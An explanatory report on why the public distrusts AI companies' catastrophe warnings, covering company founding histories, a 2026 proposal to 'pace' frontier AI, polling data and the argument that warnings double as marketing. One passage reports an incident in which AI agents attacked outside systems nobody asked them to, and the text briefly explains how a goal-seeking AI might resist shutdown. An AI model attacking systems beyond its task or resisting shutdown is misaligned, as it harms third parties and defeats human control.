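# Public distrust of AI developers' motives and the dispute over whether safety warnings serve to concentrate wealth

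## How the people who build AI came to be the people who warn about it

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions in almost any field and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The leading ones in the United States include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the AI company Elon Musk started in 2023. Leaders of all four have publicly issued risk warnings, which are statements by an AI company or its leader that AI could cause catastrophic harm. These warnings have themselves become a political issue because many people doubt the motives behind them.

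The gravest warnings concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control in which people might survive but could never again overrule the machines. The idea reached a wide readership in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Bostrom argued that true artificial intelligence might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Even without malice, a system that pursues almost any goal with more skill than people have could take resources they need or resist being switched off, because doing so helps it reach the goal.

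### Danger as a reason to build

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he also suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation" if it worked. This case for building AI assumes that it is coming regardless and that the wrong people will otherwise get there first, but leaves out the chance that one more competitor makes everybody hurry.

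Altman was just as blunt in public. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes him saying in an interview that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He added that if he were President Obama, he would put perhaps $100 billion into AI safety research.

In a June 2015 message to Musk, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman proposed holding back a letter on regulation until the new laboratory was under way, then releasing it as the reflections of someone who was now doing the work. Musk replied, "Agree on all". A sceptic can see this as a founder timing a call for rules to suit his venture. The two men were also privately discussing constraints on their own future product before they had one to sell.

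OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a non-profit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with $1 billion in commitments from Musk, Altman and other backers. The founders wrote that it was hard to picture either the benefits human-level AI might bring or the harm it might do "if built or used incorrectly". In an email three weeks earlier, which OpenAI later published, Altman had planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity".

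*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's announcement on the day it was made, including a promise of AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". By June 2026 the word "safely" was missing from OpenAI's own page. It may have been dropped very early, since an essay carried in the same month as the announcement by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, already has the shorter wording. The essayist objected to sharing the technology at all. He imagined well-meaning people breaking the monopoly on atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building one, which left the world in ruins within a week. OpenAI's founders feared that one company would control a dangerous technology, while the essayist feared that everybody would have it. People who argue in 2026 about whether safety rules would leave AI to a handful of firms are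 still choosing between those two fears.

In 2019 OpenAI stopped being purely a non-profit and set up what it called a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit and the non-profit would keep the rest. It said it made the change because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and people.

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, where he had been vice-president of research and she had been vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, AI Business reported. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a first investment round of $124 million. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it expected AI to matter about as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and that "we aren't confident it will go well".

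In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why Anthropic's founders saw the risks of AI as a reason to build it. They believed that leaving the technology alone would deprive humanity of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless. They therefore wanted Anthropic to show that a careful company can also succeed commercially, so that rivals would have to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *Anthropic*, a set of reading notes on the 2023 document, Matuschak found this reasoning unpersuasive because it didn't address incentives. Matuschak argued that founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a company that expected to resist them should explain how.

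Musk, who had left OpenAI, followed the same pattern when he launched xAI in July 2023. Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and were racing each other to build it for that reason. Altman had not wanted Google to build it first, Amodei's group had broken with OpenAI over safety, and Musk now distrusted OpenAI as well. Each new company was founded in response to an existing one and added another competitor to the race.

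### From one sentence to a call for slower progress

In a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023, a group of scientists and executives asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*), Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement named no law, agency or limit, which made it easy to sign and left open what the signatories would accept for their own companies.

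The warnings of 2026 were longer and came closer to a demand. In January Amodei published a 19,000-word essay on how powerful AI might go wrong. The dangers it described, according to Semafor, included the AI itself seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. Amodei still wanted democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies. In June Anthropic said the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, but it added that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead (Philstar, 2026).

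In July, 1,171 people who worked at frontier AI companies made the same point in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), writing that competition kept each company and each country from slowing down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown in automated AI research, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

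### September 2026

On Sunday 6 September, Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) grouped his remark with similar appeals from across the industry. On Tuesday, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that had drawn more than 150 million views two days later, according to Forlini (2026). On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

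Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without requiring companies to stop training models. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

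His other reason was an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. During a test, a swarm of the company's AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally wayward swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast depends on capability growing quickly while the agents' behaviour gets no better. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

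He also said he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

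The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Amodei calls the first "embedded evaluators". A team from a third-party evaluator would work inside each frontier AI company, with access much like an employee's. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a company's models or check its safety practices. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists offices, access badges and company laptops as part of the arrangement. Amodei compared the teams to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once, regardless of what its rivals did, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others.

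The next step is coordination among democracies, in which their frontier AI companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei conceded that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support; competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. The last step, global coordination, would include authoritarian governments as far as possible. He ranked the possible global agreements by difficulty, from a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, to testing models before release, to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Throughout Amodei's plan, American companies would slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese ones.

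Three rivals endorsed the essay the same day, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk, who heads SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct though the details "need working through". With Anthropic, that made four US companies. They had agreed to less than the headlines suggested. Some reports described a pause, but Altman said progress would stay rapid and should only be "slower than it otherwise could be". The endorsements that first weekend were mostly a line or two on social media. Altman made the firmest promise, that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

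Distrust followed just as quickly. Late that Saturday night David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve itself instead of the public. By Tuesday, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) described a general lack of trust in the companies and in the safety advocates close to them. Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public added to the distrust. Gavin Baker, another investor, granted that Amodei was surely sincere but said that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

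### Four questions in one

Baker had distinguished two things that both critics and defenders of the companies tend to merge. A risk warning raises four separate questions: whether it is sincere, whether it is true, whether the speaker profits from it, and whether the speaker should decide policy.

Evidence of a speaker's sincerity includes words said in private or before the speaker had much to gain, and acts that are easy for someone who holds a belief but hard for someone who only pretends to. Altman's email of May 2015 is fair evidence of sincerity because he didn't mean it for customers or lawmakers. It is imperfect, though, because he was courting a rich backer who was known to fear AI.

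Whether a warning is true depends on what AI systems can do and whether people can control them. The fact that OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems does not depend on what Amodei stood to gain by writing about it. Sincerity is also weak evidence that a warning is true. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that almost everyone who had claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong, "often laughably so", and presumably most of them believed what they said.

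A company can profit from a warning that is both honest and correct. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, a listed company since November 2026, included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus. But a company's motive does affect how strong its warning is as evidence. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger were real, the warning carries no information, and a listener who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent before hearing it should not change that estimate. Many suspicious listeners lower their estimate, which would make sense only if companies were more likely to warn when the danger was absent.

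The last question is who should have the authority to set the rules. An engineer may be honest and right about a danger and still have no claim to write the rules, and a legislature may sensibly adopt a rule proposed by a company with a stake in it. Baker wrote, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence," and that objection would stand even if everything in Amodei's essay were true. Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use the technology, but in his second step the companies work out limits among themselves, with support from governments.

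Sacks's dare shows how easily the questions can be confused. He offered it as a test of sincerity, and a company that gave up a lot by slowing down alone would have provided evidence that it was sincere. A refusal is harder to interpret, because someone who truly fears the technology has a reason to refuse if they expect less careful rivals to pull ahead, and someone who is only pretending can give the same reason.

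## What polls show about trust in AI companies and their leaders

About three in four Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, 45 per cent said they had no trust at all in AI company leaders, 29 per cent said "not so much", 21 per cent had some trust and 3 per cent had a lot. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 22 September found that 73 per cent of US adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

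Most young Americans in a survey reported in August also distrusted individual AI leaders. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine industry figures to act responsibly on AI. According to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, was the most distrusted, at 81 per cent. Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, followed at 79 per cent, then Amodei and Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at 75 per cent. About 70 per cent distrusted Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the least distrusted, at 65 per cent.

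That is a narrow range for nine people with such different records. Despite his long warning in January, Amodei scored slightly worse than Zuckerberg, who publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown a month after the survey. Respondents may have been judging technology executives as a group.

Many poll respondents probably knew little about some of the leaders they were asked about. In January the pollster Morning Consult ran a survey for an advocacy group, Tech Oversight Project (2026), and let people answer "don't know" or "no opinion". Of about 1,800 respondents, 44 per cent had no opinion of Altman, 30 per cent viewed him unfavourably and 26 per cent favourably. Zuckerberg is much better known. Only 18 per cent had no opinion of him, and 49 per cent viewed him unfavourably.

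The results for Anthropic also look different when respondents can say they have no opinion. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives Morning Consult's figures on AI brands for March and April, when 17 per cent of US adults trusted Anthropic to do the right thing, 9 per cent did not, and 73 per cent had no opinion. For OpenAI the shares were 32, 23 and 44 per cent. Young adults are more critical than adults in general, and people like brands more readily than billionaires, but neither difference seems large enough to explain 75 per cent distrust of Anthropic's chief executive when slightly more people trust the company than distrust it. Much of the distrust in polls about leaders seems to be a default answer from people who have no settled view of the person.

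### The technology, the companies and the people in charge

A person can rely on a chatbot's answers without trusting the company that sells it, but news reports about "trust in AI" often fail to distinguish the two. Three other surveys of Americans from 2026 help to separate them. In a February poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) asked how much people trusted AI itself. Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults a similar question on 6 May. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a yearly study with Bentley University, asked how much people trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

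| What people judged | Poll | Share expressing trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI itself | YouGov, 13–16 February 2026 | 35% ("a fair amount" or more) |
| AI itself | Morning Consult, 6 May 2026, in Laughlin | 37% ("a lot" or "some") |
| Businesses' use of AI | Gallup, 2026 | 27% ("a lot" or "some") |
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 24% ("a lot" or "some") |

Americans seem to trust AI somewhat more than the people who control it. Gaps of a few points between polls mean little because their dates and answer scales differ, but Morning Consult's May survey covered both subjects. In it, 37 per cent of respondents trusted AI, but only 12 per cent agreed that the leaders of US AI companies were "generally credible and trustworthy".

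Respondents in the poll that produced the 12 per cent figure saw a long list of positive and negative statements about the companies. While 12 per cent agreed that trustworthy people run them, 28 per cent agreed that the people who run them are not trustworthy. At least 60 per cent agreed with neither statement, so the other 88 per cent cannot all be counted as distrustful. Quinnipiac's respondents had to place themselves on a scale from a lot of trust to none, and most of the undecided presumably chose the lower half.

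People also distrust many other institutions' use of AI. Morning Consult asked which people and institutions could be trusted to use AI responsibly, and subtracted the share of respondents who distrusted each one from the share who trusted it. AI companies scored minus 14, large technology companies minus 18, news organisations minus 22 and the federal government minus 28. Even hospitals and other healthcare providers scored slightly below zero, and only friends, family and the respondents themselves scored above it. AI compares less well with other things people buy. Among the 198 categories of brands that Morning Consult tracks, tobacco had the highest level of distrust among people who knew the brands, and AI had the tenth-highest, just ahead of social media.

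Polls also show little trust in the politicians who might restrain AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 67 per cent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. The Washington Times (2026) reported that voters in an NBC News poll of 1,000 people, taken in late February and early March, did not trust either party to handle AI adequately. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. Some of those who chose the industry must have distrusted it but distrusted government at least as much.

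### How distrust has changed and who feels it most

In Gallup's yearly polling, the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026. That ended two years of slow improvement, though trust remained somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Trust fell much more steeply among adults under 30, from 30 to 20 per cent, and the share of that group with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent.

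Every month, Morning Consult measures net trust in AI brands, which is the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The average for ten leading brands peaked at about 12 points in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 in April 2026. Meanwhile, the share of adults who said they used AI chatbots rose from 31 per cent in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026. Laughlin connected the fall in trust to bad news in late 2025 about layoffs that companies attributed to AI, chatbots involved in mental-health and privacy incidents, and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings. The decline began months before the industry's leaders called for pacing in September 2026, so those warnings cannot have started it.

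It is harder to tell whether the September warnings made distrust of AI leaders worse. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39 per cent of adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society in September, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest since they began asking in March. That three-point rise could be mostly chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from its March result. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that a Pew Research Center poll found scepticism about AI at a new high in August, before the warnings. All three questions were about AI itself. A clean test would need to put the same question about leaders to similar samples shortly before and after 12 September.

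Older Americans are more wary of AI as a technology. In Morning Consult's May survey, 48 per cent of people aged 65 and over did not trust AI at all, about twice the share among millennials, who are roughly in their thirties and forties. But the youngest adults are the most suspicious of AI brands. Generation Z, the cohort after the millennials, gave these brands average net trust of 4 points in March and April, compared with 18 among millennials and 9 among baby boomers.

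Some of young adults' suspicion has little to do with AI. Laughlin noted that Generation Z trusts consumer brands of every kind less than older people do. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), which surveyed Americans under 35 from 29 July to 4 August, found that negative views of capitalism were more than twice as common as negative views of socialism. People who already doubt that large companies act for the public good have little reason to see AI companies differently.

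Income divides Americans more than party does on trust in AI. Morning Consult found that net trust in AI brands was 24 points among people earning at least $100,000 and 8 among those earning less than $50,000. The party gap was half as wide, with Republicans at 19 and Democrats at 11. Net trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly was plus 11 in the higher-income group and minus 22 in the lower-income group. People with less money may expect to benefit less from AI or to lose work to it, but Morning Consult did not ask them to explain their answers.

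Democrats and Republicans may be diverging in how much they trust AI companies. Morning Consult found that Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Gallup also found Republicans the most trusting group, but their trust fell the most over the year, from 41 to 35 per cent. Gallup asked about businesses in general, which could explain the difference.

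### Outside the United States

American opinion is a poor guide to the rest of the world. Morning Consult measures trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, and in the spring of 2026 net trust ranged from 80 points in Nigeria and 73 in India to 3 in Canada. It was 18 in the United States, 11 in the United Kingdom and 7 in Australia. Those three countries and Canada averaged about 10 points, roughly 30 below the average elsewhere. Over the previous year, net trust fell in the United States, Canada and Australia but rose in almost every other country with published figures, including the United Kingdom.

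Laughlin's figures suggest that low trust is common in rich countries generally, although he concluded that distrust is almost entirely a problem of the English-speaking developed world. The Netherlands, at 10 points, and Sweden, at 10.5, trusted ChatGPT less than the United States or Britain did, while France, Japan, Italy and Germany were all within four points of the United States. Trust was much higher in Spain and South Korea. The English-speaking countries stand out mainly because trust fell in three of the four. The figures also measure trust in a popular product, so they don't show what Nigerians or Indians think of Altman.

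Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found a similar divide across large surveys conducted in more than 30 countries between 2024 and 2026. People in Southeast Asia were consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans were less optimistic and less trusting. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found low to middling trust in both technology companies and governments to manage AI well.

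Britain has some of the most detailed evidence outside the United States. The Office for National Statistics found that 38 per cent of adults in June 2026 thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 25 per cent in August 2024 (ONS, 2026). In a December 2025 YouGov survey, only 18 per cent trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and no business sector had more people trusting its use of AI than distrusting it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the leaders' warnings in September. On 2 October, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons said they were not fans of the AI giants.

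### What people think the leaders want

Few pollsters have asked the public why AI leaders issue risk warnings. The most direct poll on this question began the day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half said that leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26 per cent said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products appear more powerful or important.

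Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded that people who doubt the industry's sincerity appear to be "a loud minority". That seems right for people who think the warnings are marketing, but the number who see some self-interest in them is probably higher. Neither of the poll's answers would have suited someone who agreed with Sacks that the warnings were a bid for regulatory capture. The answer that leaders believe their warnings would have suited Baker, who thought Amodei was sincere but still objected to his plan.

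In May, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults a broader question about motives, with a margin of error of 2.7 points (CBS News, 2026). Respondents said yes or no to whether AI companies and developers "are trying to encourage AI's use to" do each of four things. Seventy-eight per cent said yes to "give themselves more power" and the same share to "replace human workers with AI", but 71 per cent also said yes to scientific and medical advances and 68 per cent to making tasks easier (CBS News, 2026). Since 78 and 71 add up to 149, at least 49 per cent said yes to both power and scientific and medical advances, so a large share of the public attributes mixed motives to the companies. The question was about why companies promote AI and did not mention warnings.

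A third of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that AI companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks", a complaint that the debate over hype tends to overlook. Only 13 per cent agreed that the companies were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might do, and the same share said they were upfront about risks and limitations. People who think the industry says too little about danger may have in mind false information and lost jobs, the two problems that respondents most often associated with AI companies, more than the catastrophes that Amodei and Altman describe.

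The best source of people's own words is a set of conversations that YouGov held in the United States in the second half of April. An AI interviewer asked 1,184 people to imagine speaking directly to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, then followed up on their answers. YouGov did not try to make the sample representative. The participants had chosen to talk to an AI, and people who dislike AI had an obvious reason to decline. Even so, 32 per cent raised corporate responsibility, a theme that included the profit motive, and mostly in negative terms. One woman aged 25 to 34 wanted the companies kept out of decisions on regulation because "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits". A woman over 55, who said she believed in AI and had seen its uses in medicine, objected to "the likes of Elon Musk and Altman determining how my government should act".

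YouGov heard similar complaints in a matching set of 1,263 British interviews, which was also not representative. A woman in south-east England warned governments against supporting "greed masquerading as true innovation". A Scottish man aged 25 to 34 thought AI "too powerful to be in the hands of a wealthy few". He compared its destructive potential to that of nuclear weapons and said nobody would let a private company own those.

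### Fearing the danger and distrusting the people who warn of it

The Scottish man accepted the leaders' account of the danger and gave it as his reason for not wanting them in charge. Many Americans share both his worry and his distrust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47 per cent of respondents must have given both answers.

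The share of people who fear extinction depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac asked about concern over a potential threat, which people can feel without thinking the threat likely. Politico's poll asked how large the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 63 per cent called it at least moderate, including 17 per cent who thought it almost certain. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In Morning Consult's May survey, 20 per cent agreed that there was a real risk of the companies' products ending human civilisation. Together, the polls suggest that most Americans consider a catastrophe possible and about a quarter expect one.

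People can fear a danger and still distrust the person who describes it, because trusting someone as a leader also requires confidence in what they will do when safety costs money. If the Politico and Quinnipiac results both hold for the whole country, about half of Americans think AI leaders mean their warnings, and three-quarters have little or no trust in those leaders. At least roughly a quarter of Americans must then hold both views.

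Distrust of those in control is probably part of many people's fear of AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. People who mainly worry about what the powerful will do with AI have good reason to count the heads of AI companies among the dangers. Most Americans also worried in September that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

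The warnings may also damage trust in those who issue them, since people may wonder why a leader who says a product could kill everyone keeps building it. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) observed in March that a message that works well on investors can frighten consumers. The polls show only that fear and distrust often occur together. They cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of layoffs, deepfakes or a general dislike of billionaires.

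Most people have also had little need to reconcile the two views, because AI ranks low among their worries. Only 6 per cent of voters in Jain's survey named it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought human extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as one of their two issues.

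## The view that warnings sell the product or distract from present harms

In a September Politico poll, about a quarter of Americans said AI leaders' warnings of extinction were marketing. Several scholars and journalists who study technology have made the same charge, arguing that a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. Other critics, less concerned with sales, argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does to workers, artists and people whom automated systems misjudge. Either argument could be right without the other, since a warning might take up a legislature's time without increasing sales, or help sales while the public keeps worrying about jobs.

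### Danger as an advertisement

The argument that warnings act as advertising takes the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. He coined it in 2021, and *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes it as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". If a promoter says that software will soon do all office work and set people free, and a critic answers that it will leave them destitute, both are telling the public that the software can do the work, which may be false.

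Vinsel was writing about critics of technology, not about companies that criticise their own products. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* discussed his essay and connected it to industry, with the remark that people say a technology could ruin everyone "when they're selling something".

In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour applied Vinsel's idea to the warnings of September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Seymour accepted that both believed what they said, but argued that they had misunderstood the technology. Researchers say that a model has "goals" because this helps them predict what it will do. Seymour thinks they then slip into treating those goals as real causes that could produce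 further goals, such as staying switched on.

The advertising argument depends heavily on whether he is right about that. A warning about imaginary abilities is hype whatever its motive, but if the abilities are real, the warning is accurate, though it may also help sales. The July attack by OpenAI's agents was real, whether or not "goal" is the right word for what drove them.

Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be alarm and advertising at once, "intentional or not". He wrote: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". His argument doesn't depend on AI's abilities being imaginary. AI is extremely expensive to build and its business model is still speculative, so companies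 need people to believe that the technology is extraordinary.

Serazio's own research suggests that companies seldom use this pitch on ordinary consumers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The advertisers offered to organise book clubs and help children write fan letters. There is at least one exception, a July commercial in which Anthropic presented itself as a company that asks the "hard questions" about AI (Landymore, 2026, *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*).

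Investors and large organisations are a more plausible audience. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts about the Anthropic employees' warnings two days before Amodei published his essay on pacing. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might count in the companies' favour. If AI is a serious threat, he reasoned, buying it is no longer optional for governments and businesses, because they need it to defend themselves. He also said of the attention, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", meaning a company's presentations to investors before it sells shares to the public.

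Other people in finance disagreed with Singh or did not care. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that the end of civilisation did not come up in his meetings. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared that such talk would backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting other shareholders' stakes. Peck's interviews show how a warning could plausibly raise a company's value, but they don't establish that one did.

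The timing of some warnings has fed suspicion. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026) pointed out that within two weeks in June, both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. But companies that issue warnings, models and financial documents this often will have them coincide without planning it. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) described the 80 pages on risk in Anthropic's early prospectus, but these are even weaker grounds for suspicion, because investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk.

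Some of the warnings also make poor advertisements. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) is a Chinese account of a discussion among editors at the technology site TechCrunch. Kirsten Korosec thought that stories of models breaking their limits could work as a display of strength, even if unplanned, and that investors might pay more for a more dangerous model. Sean O'Kane disagreed, saying that the recent incidents did not look like polished publicity. They suggested that companies might not fully understand how their models behaved, which few customers want to hear about software they are about to install.

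### Two models that companies held back

Refusing to release a model is a stronger form of warning because the company gives something up. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could extend a sentence or two into several paragraphs of plausible prose. It published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the results. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

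People who regard warnings as publicity often cite GPT-2 because the harms OpenAI warned about did not appear when expected. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, but it set up its capped-profit company the following month and needed investors. However, a cautious laboratory unsure what its model could do would also have released it in stages and been wrong in the same way. The episode is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, even though it is good evidence that the company misjudged the risk.

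Amodei, who was at OpenAI in 2019, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. In April 2026 his own company, Anthropic, held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of significant flaws that attackers could exploit in major operating systems and web browsers. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvao, 2026) describes how Anthropic instead gave access to a coalition that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, along with $100 million in credits for using the model. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

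The warning and the sales pitch are hard to separate here because both concern the same ability. In *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), AWS told its customers that Mythos could find sophisticated vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them, and called it "a fundamentally new model class". A security team would want the model for the same reason it was dangerous, so Anthropic could hardly have described the risk honestly without making the product sound impressive.

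Sam Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos was "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, announces that they are about to drop it on you, and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. He added that some people in technology use safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group, and that OpenAI would lean towards wider release.

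Altman was a competitor with his own product to promote, and his company had done something similar with GPT-2. His comparison also gets the direction of the money wrong, since the $100 million in Project Glasswing was credit that Anthropic gave its partners. But companies often use free credit to win customers, so this error doesn't refute his broader point. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, had no product to sell and also took the danger seriously. He said that Mythos's abilities required urgent international cooperation, Fortune reported on 17 April.

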